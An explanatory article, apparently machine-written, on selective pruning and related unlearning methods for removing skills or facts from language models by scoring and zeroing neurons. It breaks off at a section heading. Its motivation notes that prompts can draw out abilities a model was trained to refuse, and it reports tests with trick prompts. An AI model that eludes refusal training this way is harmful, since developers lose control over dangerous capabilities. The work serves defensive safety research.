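# Selective pruning: removing knowledge and skills from language models by deleting the neurons that fire on them

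## Neurons, forget data and retain data

Selective pruning is a technique for removing one skill or body of knowledge from a trained language model while keeping the others. It involves running the model on text that exemplifies the unwanted skill and on text that exemplifies what the model should keep, then switching off the neurons (internal units) that respond far more strongly to the unwanted text. The model gets no further training. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) sets out the method for language models, building on their 2023 workshop paper, *Dissecting Large Language Models*.

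Selective pruning belongs to machine unlearning, the field that studies how to remove knowledge and skills from a model after training. The usual motive is to reduce risk. Developers can train a model to decline dangerous requests, but the ability to fulfil them may well stay in the weights, and users keep finding prompts that bring it out. Such prompts would not work if the ability had really been removed. Pochinkov and Schoots used computer programming as a stand-in for a dangerous skill because it is powerful, has excellent public datasets and is fairly harmless to experiment on.

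### What a neuron is

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates that vector through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a typical transformer, the feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

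The original feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. The input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ turn it into a longer list of numbers, the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$ return the list to its original length. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU is a similar but smoother function. In T5-Base, a Google model, the vector has 768 entries and the longer list has 3,072.

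Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, define it as one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ together with the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Write $k_i$ for the row and $v_i$ for the column. The neuron's activation on a token is the single number $a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$, and the whole layer becomes a sum over neurons:

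$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Most recent models use a gated version with three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such layers on T5, cutting the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 so that the parameter count stayed level. Prediction loss on held-out text fell from 1.677 with plain ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU, the variant whose $\sigma$ is a smooth function called SiLU or Swish. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated variant, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users.

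In a gated layer, the neuron's activation is the product that goes into $W_{\text{down}}$. Terminology varies between papers. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) call the list of products the key vector and use "pre-activation" only for the gate's value before $\sigma$, which one of their methods adjusts.

The gate also changes what the sign of an activation means. A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out. When the gate is open and the other factor is below zero, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Counting how often a gated neuron's activation exceeds zero therefore misses a good part of the neuron's use.

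### Keys and values

The sum over neurons can naturally be read as a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat $k_i$ as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far and $v_i$ as the value that the layer adds to its output when the pattern appears. Only the coefficient $a_i$ varies from token to token, while $v_i$ stays fixed. Setting $a_i$ to zero therefore removes exactly $a_i v_i$ from the layer's output, and changes nothing on tokens where $a_i$ was already zero. This is why deleting neurons looks like a promising way to delete skills.

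To test whether the keys match patterns a person would recognise, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From about the tenth layer up they were more often topics, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

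The evidence on values is weaker. The same team converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens, then compared the top-ranked token with the one that actually followed the input that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In higher layers, they matched for up to about 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. So a neuron usually contributes only part of a prediction, and removing a skill will probably require removing many neurons.

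All of that comes from one small model trained on Wikipedia text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) revisited the question with newer models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which have gated layers. It compared the models' own neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations in more interpretable units. The two scored similarly on most measures. When simple classifiers had to recognise a property such as sentiment from a few units, accuracy was 0.876 with Llama's neurons and 0.879 with the autoencoder's features. A copy of the network with random weights reached 0.837 on the same test, so the test gives only modest support to the idea that trained neurons represent recognisable concepts.

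### Forgetting a skill, not a document

Machine unlearning began as a way to remove the influence of individual records. When someone withdraws consent for their data, the developer wants a model that behaves as though the record had never been in the training set. This is called data-point unlearning, and the obvious way to evaluate it is to compare the model with one retrained without the record.

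A model learns a skill such as Python from an enormous number of files, tutorials and forum posts that nobody could list, so there is no single record to delete. Selective pruning aims to make the model do badly at the skill, whichever documents taught it. It starts from a *forget set*, text that exemplifies the skill or knowledge to remove, and this text need not have appeared in training. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that the method works only where some dataset captures the skill neatly, and that no such dataset exists for many worrying abilities.

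The method also uses a *retain set*, text that exemplifies what the model must keep, because the forget set includes much besides the skill to be removed. Program code, for example, contains spaces, brackets and ordinary English words, so the neurons that handle those also fire on code. Comparing each neuron's activity on the two sets protects the neurons used for both.

The comparison between the forget and retain sets is weaker when one contains data that belongs in the other. In their main experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots used source code from GitHub as the forget set and the Pile, a large general collection of text, as the retain set. About 10% of the Pile is code, so they filtered out everything labelled as coming from GitHub. They expected that more thorough filtering would have improved their results slightly. For each set, they collected activations over 100,000 next-token predictions,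 cutting texts at 1,000 tokens to cover more documents. They tried samples from a thousand to a million predictions, and larger samples made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower.

Another risk is that a narrow retain set leaves other abilities unprotected. Li, Sun and Weng used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to make models forget one skill while retaining the other. Neither dataset protects knowledge of history or French, so they also tested each edited model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

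The term "pruning" comes from work on shrinking networks so that they take less computation to run. Engineers remove the weights or neurons that a model uses least, hoping to preserve its performance. Selective pruning is meant to lower performance on the forget set, so it may delete very active neurons if their activity is concentrated on that set. Much pruning for speed removes single weights, but selective pruning removes whole neurons because Pochinkov and Schoots wanted to learn whether skills can be separated at that level.

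The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further, for instance to raise its error on the forget set. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, and it needs gradients, which take much more computation than predictions. Pochinkov and Schoots cite estimates that such methods cost between 2% and 9% as much as retraining from scratch, which is a lot of money for a large model. Their own method needs only ordinary predictions on the two datasets and a ranking of the results, and they ran everything on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They also hypothesized that deleting neurons is more likely than other forms of control to remove a skill rather than hide it, but because of the expense they did not retrain the pruned models to see whether the skill came back.

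### Sparse firing and shared neurons

Selective pruning assumes that most neurons have activations at or near zero on most inputs, and that some of the neurons that do fire mainly serve one domain.

In some language models, most feed-forward neurons are inactive on any given token. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that on average only 3.0% of the feed-forward activations in T5-Base were non-zero. In the model's first layer, about 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than one token in ten, but none was always inactive. Recent models that still produce exact zeros show the same pattern. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU.

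Gated models with SiLU or GELU have hardly any exact zeros, so for them the claim has to be about values too small to matter. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They kept only the largest activations on each token, zeroed the rest, and measured how many they could zero before average accuracy dropped by 1%. All the models tolerated a substantial amount of zeroing, and larger ones tended to tolerate more, though the limit varied considerably between tasks. The same held inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through 8 of 128 separate feed-forward blocks per layer. These results are encouraging for selective pruning but don't fully justify it, because Szatkowski and colleagues chose which activations to drop separately for each token,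 whereas pruning removes a neuron for every token, including the few where it was needed.

Sparse firing alone is also not evidence for the second part of the assumption. A neuron that fires on one token in twenty might be firing on semicolons. Li, You and colleagues trained an image model on random labels and still found that fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active, so sparsity can arise without meaningful labels for neurons to specialise in.

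Zhang and colleagues looked for specialised neurons directly, using 576 small tests of three types: telling apart two senses of a word, recognising false statements of fact, and standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they picked the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the right answer. Tests of the same type shared many more of these neurons than tests of different types did, and networks with random weights showed no such grouping, so some neurons are specialised. But the neurons picked for the fact tests and those picked for the language tasks also overlapped more than expected by chance, so other neurons have more than one function.

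A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is *polysemantic*, and such neurons are a threat to selective pruning. Li, Sun and Weng give two examples from Gemma-2B. Both neurons fired strongly on programming keywords and brackets, but they also activated positively on numerical tokens, which a model needs for arithmetic. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 patterns per key, which also suggests polysemanticity, although some of those patterns may be closely related.

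Researchers disagree about how specialised individual neurons are. Gerstner and Schütze summarise one view, that a model stores its concepts in superposition, with each concept a direction spread over several neurons and each neuron taking part in several concepts. If that were true throughout the model, no set of neurons would correspond only to Python. A middle position is that concepts correspond to small combinations of neurons, some of which contain just one neuron.

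Selective pruning can fail in two ways when a neuron is polysemantic. If the neuron fires on both the forget set and the retain set, it gets a middling score and isn't pruned, so part of the unwanted skill remains. If it fires on the forget set and on other kinds of text that the retain set lacks, it gets a high score and is pruned, and the damage goes unnoticed until someone tests for it.

### Measuring the loss, and the order of work

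Two measures recur throughout this work. *Next-token accuracy* is the share of positions in a text where the model's most probable next token is the one that follows. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

A model's accuracy before pruning depends on the kind of text. In the experiments of Pochinkov and Schoots, Meta's OPT-1.3B initially predicted 70.5% of tokens correctly on code and 51.3% on the Pile. Their reported losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 6.5 and 12.5. Code is more predictable than general prose, so if pruning left the model at 50% on both, its accuracy would have fallen by 20.5 percentage points on code but only 1.3 on the Pile. The measure to watch is therefore *selectivity*, how much further performance falls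 on the forget set than on the retain set.

The engineer first assembles the forget set and the retain set, then scores every neuron by comparing its activity on the two. The engineer next decides which layers and components to prune, and zeroes or weakens the neurons with the highest scores. After pruning, the engineer measures what the model has lost on both sets and on broader tests. In a final relearning test, the engineer fine-tunes the pruned model to see how quickly the skill returns.

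## Scoring neurons by how differently they fire

To rank neurons for removal, the engineer measures how much each neuron matters on the forget set and on the retain set, then compares the two measurements. Pochinkov and Schoots call each measurement the neuron's *importance* for that dataset, and the comparison its *score*.

The researchers measure a neuron's importance for a dataset by how much its activations differ from zero. When they plotted how often neurons took each activation value, most neurons had a tall spike at zero, so they assume that an activation of zero carries no information.

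### Four measures of importance

Let $a(t)$ be a neuron's activation on token $t$, let $\bar a$ be its average, and let $N$ be the number of tokens in the sample. The four statistics are

$$I_{\text{freq}}=\frac{\#\{t : a(t)>0\}}{N},\qquad I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t |a(t)|,$$

$$I_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t a(t)^2},\qquad I_{\text{std}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(a(t)-\bar a\big)^2}.$$

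The frequency $I_{\text{freq}}$ is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so this is the simplest measure of use, but it ignores how strongly the neuron fires. The mean absolute value and the root mean square both take strength into account, and the root mean square gives extra weight to rare, large activations. The standard deviation is motivated by information theory. The more values a neuron takes, the more information about the input it can carry to later layers, so a neuron stuck at one value carries none, however large that value is.

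The four measures can give very different scores. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, while a second has an activation of 0.1 on every token. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. The second neuron's frequency score is 100 times the first's, but its root mean square is only a tenth of the first's, and its standard deviation is zero.

The importance measures also react differently to a change of dataset. Suppose a neuron fires sixteen times as often on code as on prose, but equally strongly when it fires. It is sixteen times as important on code by frequency or mean absolute value, but only four times as important by root mean square, because of the square root. Standard deviation can miss a difference entirely. In an extreme case that real neurons rarely match, a neuron with an activation of exactly 2.0 on every code token and zero on every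 prose token would distinguish the two perfectly, yet its standard deviation would be zero on both.

The best statistic varies with the model and the component. Pochinkov and Schoots use the mean absolute value unless they say otherwise, because it did well most consistently.

Frequency is not useful for scoring attention neurons. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens so far, and an attention neuron is one entry of that average before the head's output weights are applied. No activation function cuts off the negative values, so a neuron can swing as far below zero as above it. Frequency can't distinguish a neuron that swings between −3 and 3 from one that swings between −0.001 and 0.001, because both are above zero about half the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore applied only the other three statistics to attention neurons. Gated feed-forward neurons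 present a similar problem.

All four statistics measure how active a neuron is, which is only a proxy for its effect on the model's output. A neuron may fire strongly on code but contribute little to predicting it. Estimating that contribution directly requires something like gradient attribution, which takes more compute.

### The ratio and its constant

The score divides one importance by the other:

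$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The neurons with the highest scores go first.

Pochinkov and Schoots also considered the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, but rejected it because it doesn't show which dataset a neuron is more active on. If a neuron's activations have the same centre on both datasets but spread much more widely on one, the divergence is large whichever dataset has the wider spread. A neuron that fires strongly on prose and weakly on code could therefore rank as high as one that does the reverse. The KL divergence would register any difference between a neuron's behaviour on code and on prose, including differences in shape that an average misses. However, it takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate when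 the distribution has an irregular shape, as with one attention neuron in OPT-125M whose activations have two separate peaks.

An invented example shows how the ratio behaves. The figures for code and text are mean absolute activations, and the constant is 0.01.

| Neuron | Code | Text | Score | Ratio without the constant | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 12 | 0.55 |
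| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.0039 |

Neuron C is almost silent everywhere. Without the constant, it would rank first, but zeroing it would probably change almost nothing. A model may have many such neurons, and they could make up most of the neurons removed when pruning, for example, 2% of the total. The constant moves C to the bottom of the ranking and barely affects B.

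The engineer has to choose $\epsilon$ with the model's usual activations in mind. When a neuron's retain importance is far below $\epsilon$, its score is roughly its forget importance divided by $\epsilon$, so forget importance alone effectively determines how such neurons rank against each other. In a model whose activations were typically around 0.001, a constant of 0.01 would make this true of nearly every neuron, and the retain set would barely affect the ranking.

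Ranking by plain difference needs no constant, because C's difference is tiny anyway, but it places B close behind A, and B is a much worse neuron to delete. Zeroing three neurons like B would remove 6.0 units of activation on code and 4.5 on ordinary text. Zeroing ten neurons like A would remove the same 6.0 on code and only 0.5 on text. The ratio ranks neurons by how much forget-set activity their deletion removes for each unit of retain-set activity lost, while the difference favours neurons with large activations, even if they are nearly as active on everything else. Someone who wanted to disable a skill with as few deletions as possible, and cared less about the damage, might prefer the difference. Neuron Adjust, a method from Li, Sun and Weng, ranks neurons by a difference in means.

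There is also a technical reason to prefer the ratio. In a ReLU layer, one can double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing anything the model computes. The neuron's activations double on both datasets, and so does the plain difference, but the ratio stays the same. So the plain difference depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. (The constant lets a little of that dependence back in, which is one more reason to keep it small.)

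### Collecting the activations

A feed-forward layer with 3,072 neurons produces about 307 million activations over 100,000 tokens, and a model has many layers. Pochinkov and Schoots avoid storing them by keeping running averages. For the mean absolute value, the program holds one number $m$ per neuron and updates it at the $n$-th token:

$$m_n = m_{n-1}+\frac{|a_n|-m_{n-1}}{n}.$$

The root mean square needs only a running average of the squares, and the standard deviation also needs a running mean, so memory use doesn't grow with sample size.

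They record activations only at positions where they can check the model's prediction, which excludes the last token of each text because nothing follows it. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text, so for this model they pick 15% of the tokens at random and record activations only at those positions. Of these tokens, they hide 80%, swap 10% for random tokens and leave 10% unchanged, which is close to how RoBERTa was trained.

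Larger samples made the pruning more precise, probably largely because they better measure neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, a sample of 1,000 tokens will most likely contain no firings, so the neuron's retain importance will be zero and its score too high. A sample of 100,000 tokens will contain about ten firings.

The cap of 1,000 tokens per text helps for a related reason. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from a few long source files would be less representative than the same number from many texts. The cap ensures that the sample includes at least 100 texts.

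The invented example also shows the effect of filtering the GitHub code out of the Pile. If Pochinkov and Schoots had left it in and code had made up 10% of the retain set, neuron A's average there would have been $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.60=0.105$, and its score would have dropped from 10.0 to 5.2. Even a neuron that was silent on prose could not have scored above 10.

Perhaps surprisingly, this sort of contamination does little to the order of the neurons. If $r$ is a neuron's true ratio and a share $c$ of the retain set resembles the forget set, then the contaminated ratio, leaving out the constant, is

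$$\frac{r}{(1-c)+cr},$$

which still rises whenever $r$ rises. That fits their expectation that more thorough filtering would have improved the results only slightly. Contamination does harm in other ways. It squeezes the highest scores together, so sampling noise can reorder them more easily. If the stray code is mostly in one language, it protects the neurons for that language. It also distorts the evaluation: if pruning cut accuracy on code by 50 percentage points, a retain set that was 10% code would show a loss of 5 points even if prose had not suffered at all.

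For other tasks, Pochinkov and Schoots matched the two sets more closely. To remove an image classifier's ability to recognize birds, they used the bird classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the forget set and all the other classes as the retain set. To remove toxicity, they used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. Comments rated 0.8 or more formed the forget set, and those rated 0.2 or less formed the retain set. Using the same kind of writing in both sets helps isolate toxicity, but the retain set then contains little mathematics or French, so pruning may damage those skills.

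### When the retain set is too narrow

Another invented neuron, D, shows why the retain set needs to be broad. It averages 0.60 on code, 0.05 on prose and 0.50 on arithmetic. If the retain set contains only prose, D scores 10.0, the same as neuron A, and the engineer deletes it.

If arithmetic makes up 1% of the retain set, D's retain importance rises only from 0.05 to 0.0545, and its score is still 9.3. Lowering the score to 4.0 requires a share of about 20%. Because importance is an average over tokens, an ability is protected in proportion to how much of the text uses it. A broad collection such as the Pile covers many abilities but gives the rarer ones very little weight. An engineer who wants to preserve a particular ability should therefore probably give it a larger share of the retain set than it has in ordinary text.

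Pochinkov and Schoots did not compare broader and narrower retain sets for the same skill. The closest evidence comes from a scoring method built for models that handle both images and text.

### MANU: scores for images and text

A user may be able to get a person's details from a multimodal model either by asking about a photograph or by asking in words alone. Unlearning methods designed for text-only models, when applied to questions with photographs, tend to leave the answers to text-only questions in place. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced MANU to remove the answers to both kinds of question. It prunes feed-forward neurons in both the image-processing and language-processing parts of the model.

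MANU rebuilds the four statistics as contrasts between the two input formats. Write $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$ for a neuron's mean absolute activation on inputs with an image, and $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$ for its mean absolute activation on inputs of text alone. The new version of the mean absolute value is

$$I_{\text{abs}}=\frac{|\bar Z_{\text{multi}}-\bar Z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}}+\bar Z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon}.$$

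The frequency statistic has the same form, with counts in place of averages. It counts activations whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, so it includes strongly negative activations, which the original frequency measure missed. The root-mean-square statistic compares sums of squares, and the fourth statistic combines the variances within the two formats. MANU adds the four statistics to get a neuron's importance for a dataset, then scores the neuron by dividing its forget importance by its retain importance plus a constant. It sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

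A neuron that fires equally hard and equally often with and without the photograph gets zero on three of the four statistics, even if it stores the person's details for both formats. Its importance then depends entirely on the variance term. This is odd, because the aim is to remove knowledge that users can reach either way, and one might have expected such neurons to be prime targets.

Liu and colleagues tested MANU on models they had first fine-tuned on 500 invented personal profiles. With 10% of the profiles as the forget set, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over both formats, was as follows.

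| Model | Neurons pruned | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| | 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| | 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| | 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | none | 54.5% | 47.5% | 52.8% |
| | 2% | 36.5% | 44.0% | 50.8% |
| | 5% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| | 10% | 30.2% | 35.8% | 48.9% |

At 2%, the pruning is clearly selective in both models. In LLaVA, accuracy falls by 10.8 points on the forget set and 1.8 on the retain set. At 10%, the falls are 14.3 and 12.5, so nearly all the added damage is general. Pruning stays more selective in Idefics2, where the falls at 10% are 24.2 and 11.8. Liu and colleagues found that MANU balanced forgetting and retention better than several fine-tuning methods and a prompt telling the model to withhold personal details. They did not compare it with the original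 selective pruning score, so it is unclear from their results whether the contrast between formats helps. They describe the work as preliminary.

Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a less favourable test in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*. They built a benchmark of 1,000 invented people and gave each unlearning method a retain sample no larger than the forget set, reasoning that developers rarely have access to everything they want to keep. When 5% of the people are to be forgotten, the forget set and the retain sample each cover about 50 people.

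MANU was barely selective under these conditions. Zeng and colleagues measured memory by ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between two answers from 0 to 1. On questions with images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.546 for the people it was supposed to forget, and from 0.705 to 0.540 for the people it was supposed to remember. On text questions, the scores fell by 0.173 and 0.178 respectively. The only sign of selectivity appeared when the model was supposed to forget 15% of the people, where the image scores ended at 0.317 for the forget set and 0.445 for the retain set. But a language model that graded the answers for factual accuracy out of 10 gave the retain set a slightly lower score than the forget set, 1.99 against 2.10.

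The small retain sample is a plausible cause, but Zeng and colleagues did not vary its size relative to the forget set, and their models and data differ from those of Liu and colleagues. Alternatively, the task may be too fine-grained. The questions in both sets follow the same templates and differ only in the faces, names and facts, so there may be hardly any neurons that specialise in one group of invented people, and a larger retain set would not change that.

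### Variance on the forget set alone

A score can also ignore the retain set. The first stage of CRU, the method in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), scores units using only forget-set examples. It averages each unit's activations over the tokens of each example, then calculates the variance of these averages across examples. It selects the units with the highest variance, by default the top 5%, in each of the last four layers.

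The units they call neurons are entries of the token's vector as it passes between layers, and each entry mixes the output of many feed-forward neurons and attention heads. They argue for using variance because a unit that hardly changes across examples of a concept is unlikely to carry it. This seems reasonable for a set of separate facts, where the examples differ in content. It is less convincing for a skill, because a unit that was equally active on every Python file would have low variance but would be a natural one to remove.

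Some units may vary a lot on any text. To check, Prenkaj and colleagues selected units twice, once with 40 forget-set examples and once with 40 retain-set examples, and counted how many units from the first selection also appeared in the second. The overlap was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, 38% for DeepSeek 7B, 46% for Phi-3 Mini and 59% for Qwen2.5 7B. They describe this as a minority, but for Qwen it is a majority. Two unrelated selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their units, so the overlap is five to twelve times what chance would give. Variance on the forget set evidently reflects a lot of general activity.

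In a second check, they replaced the selected units with the same number of random ones from the same layers, and the model forgot almost nothing. So the choice of units matters, but this may be because high-variance units affect the output more whatever the topic. A comparison with units selected from the retain set would have been more informative.

CRU can tolerate a crude selection because it doesn't delete the units. In its second stage, a small trained network in each of the four layers reads the current token's vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, for every selected unit. The model multiplies the unit by its gate. Training minimises

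$$\bar w_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,(\bar w_{\text{retain}}-1)^2,$$

where $\bar w_{\text{forget}}$ and $\bar w_{\text{retain}}$ are the average gates on the two sets and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain set therefore enters here instead of in the score. If the gates could not tell the two sets apart, both averages would settle at $1-1/(2\lambda)$, which is 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, they averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget inputs and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain inputs. The gates do distinguish the two, although they also weaken the selected units somewhat on text that the model should handle normally.

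On the larger TOFU forget set, two fine-tuning methods made Llama forget almost completely but reduced a combined measure of its remaining usefulness to zero, while CRU kept it at 0.53. Prenkaj and colleagues also tested Phi-3 Mini on 20 targets from RWKU, a benchmark about real people. CRU reduced the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.532 to 0.048. On prompts designed to trick the model into answering, the overlap was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. However, the model's accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.1% to 63.6% with CRU, while the competing methods stayed within a point of the original.

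In a trial on three other RWKU targets, selecting the top 1% of units instead of the top 10% made forgetting less effective and lowered general performance. Prenkaj and colleagues explain that the gates compensate by closing harder on the units still selected. Selective pruning has no equivalent effect, because a pruned neuron is already at zero.

CRU leaves every weight of the original model untouched, so deleting the gating networks restores that model exactly, which Prenkaj and colleagues list as an advantage. This contradicts their conclusion that the knowledge is gone and not merely harder to reach. Their tests with trick prompts are good evidence that users who can only send text to the model can't recover the knowledge, but anyone with a copy of the weights can recover it by removing the gates.

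## Finding the neurons behind a single fact by gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates how much a neuron's firing changes the model's output. Activation statistics are only a proxy for this effect. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues used gradient attribution to look for the neurons behind single facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They called these *knowledge neurons* and tried to erase knowledge by zeroing them. They used BERT-base, an early Google model that learned to fill in hidden words and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Selective pruning draws on their work.

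### From a fact to a handful of neurons

Dai and colleagues write each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A template turns the triple into a *cloze* prompt, a sentence with a blank for the answer: "The capital of Ireland is ___". They look only at neuron activations at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

Let $P(w)$ be the probability BERT gives to the correct answer when the researchers fix one neuron's activation at $w$, and let $\bar w$ be the activation the neuron really has on that prompt. The neuron's attribution is

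$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar w)\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient $P'$ is the rate at which the correct answer's probability changes with the neuron's activation. *Integrated gradients* integrates this rate from zero to the actual activation, which gives the total change, so the expression equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$. Zeroing only this neuron would lower the correct answer's probability by that amount.

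In practice, Dai and colleagues replace the integral with a sum of $m=20$ steps:

$$\text{Attr}\approx\frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}P'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar w\right).$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0, and the gradients at four steps, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, are 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The gradients sum to 0.40, so the attribution is $2.0/4\times0.40=0.20$, meaning the neuron accounts for about 20 percentage points of the answer's probability. The gradient at the actual activation alone would give only $2.0\times0.04=0.08$, because the neuron's influence has mostly levelled off by then. If the gradient falls in a straight line, the exact attribution is 0.24, and twenty steps would give 0.232.

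Scaling each neuron separately would take over 6.6 million gradient calculations for one fact with nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds on Nvidia V100 graphics cards, so they presumably scaled many neurons up from zero together. If so, a neuron's score is its share of the change they produce together, which only approximates the effect of deleting that neuron alone.

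For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these may be responding to the prompt's wording or grammar. To filter them out, they repeat the calculation with paraphrases of the prompt and keep only the neurons that pass the threshold on a large enough share of them. They start with a share of 70% and move it up or down by five percentage points, separately for each relation, until the average fact has between two and five neurons. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore largely a result of this setting, not evidence that BERT stores facts so compactly.

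### What zeroing them did

The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of prompt templates written by experts. Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. They found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Zeroing these reduced the correct answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Both figures are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the answer could easily remain BERT's first choice.

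For comparison, the same procedure with raw activation as the score picked an average of 3.96 neurons per fact, but zeroing them reduced the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them also reduced it, by 1.27%.

Attribution's win in this comparison is unsurprising, because it scores neurons by an estimate of the quantity the test measures, and Dai and colleagues describe no separate prompts for the test. In a more independent check, they measured the average activation of each group of neurons on three kinds of sentences from the web.

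| Text | Neurons picked by attribution | Neurons picked by raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions both Ireland and Dublin (or the equivalent) | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Mentions only Ireland | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons picked by raw activation were nearly as active on random text as on text about the fact. Two facts with different relations shared 1.92 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 of the neurons picked by attribution. This baseline had no retain set, so it could not screen out neurons that are active on all kinds of text.

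Dividing activity on the relevant text by activity on random text would have given the neurons chosen by raw activation a score of about 1.1, so selective pruning would not have removed them. The knowledge neurons have the kind of contrast that produces a high score. The poor result for raw activation is therefore not evidence against differential scores, but it doesn't prove that they work for facts either, because many other neurons might show the same contrast without affecting the answer. The activity figures used here are plain averages, in which positive and negative activations can cancel, so the comparison with mean absolute values is rough.

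The knowledge neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as to the names. The two neurons for Dublin averaged an activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called it Ireland's capital and largest city, and −0.30 on a sentence that recommended it to visitors.

### Erasing a relation

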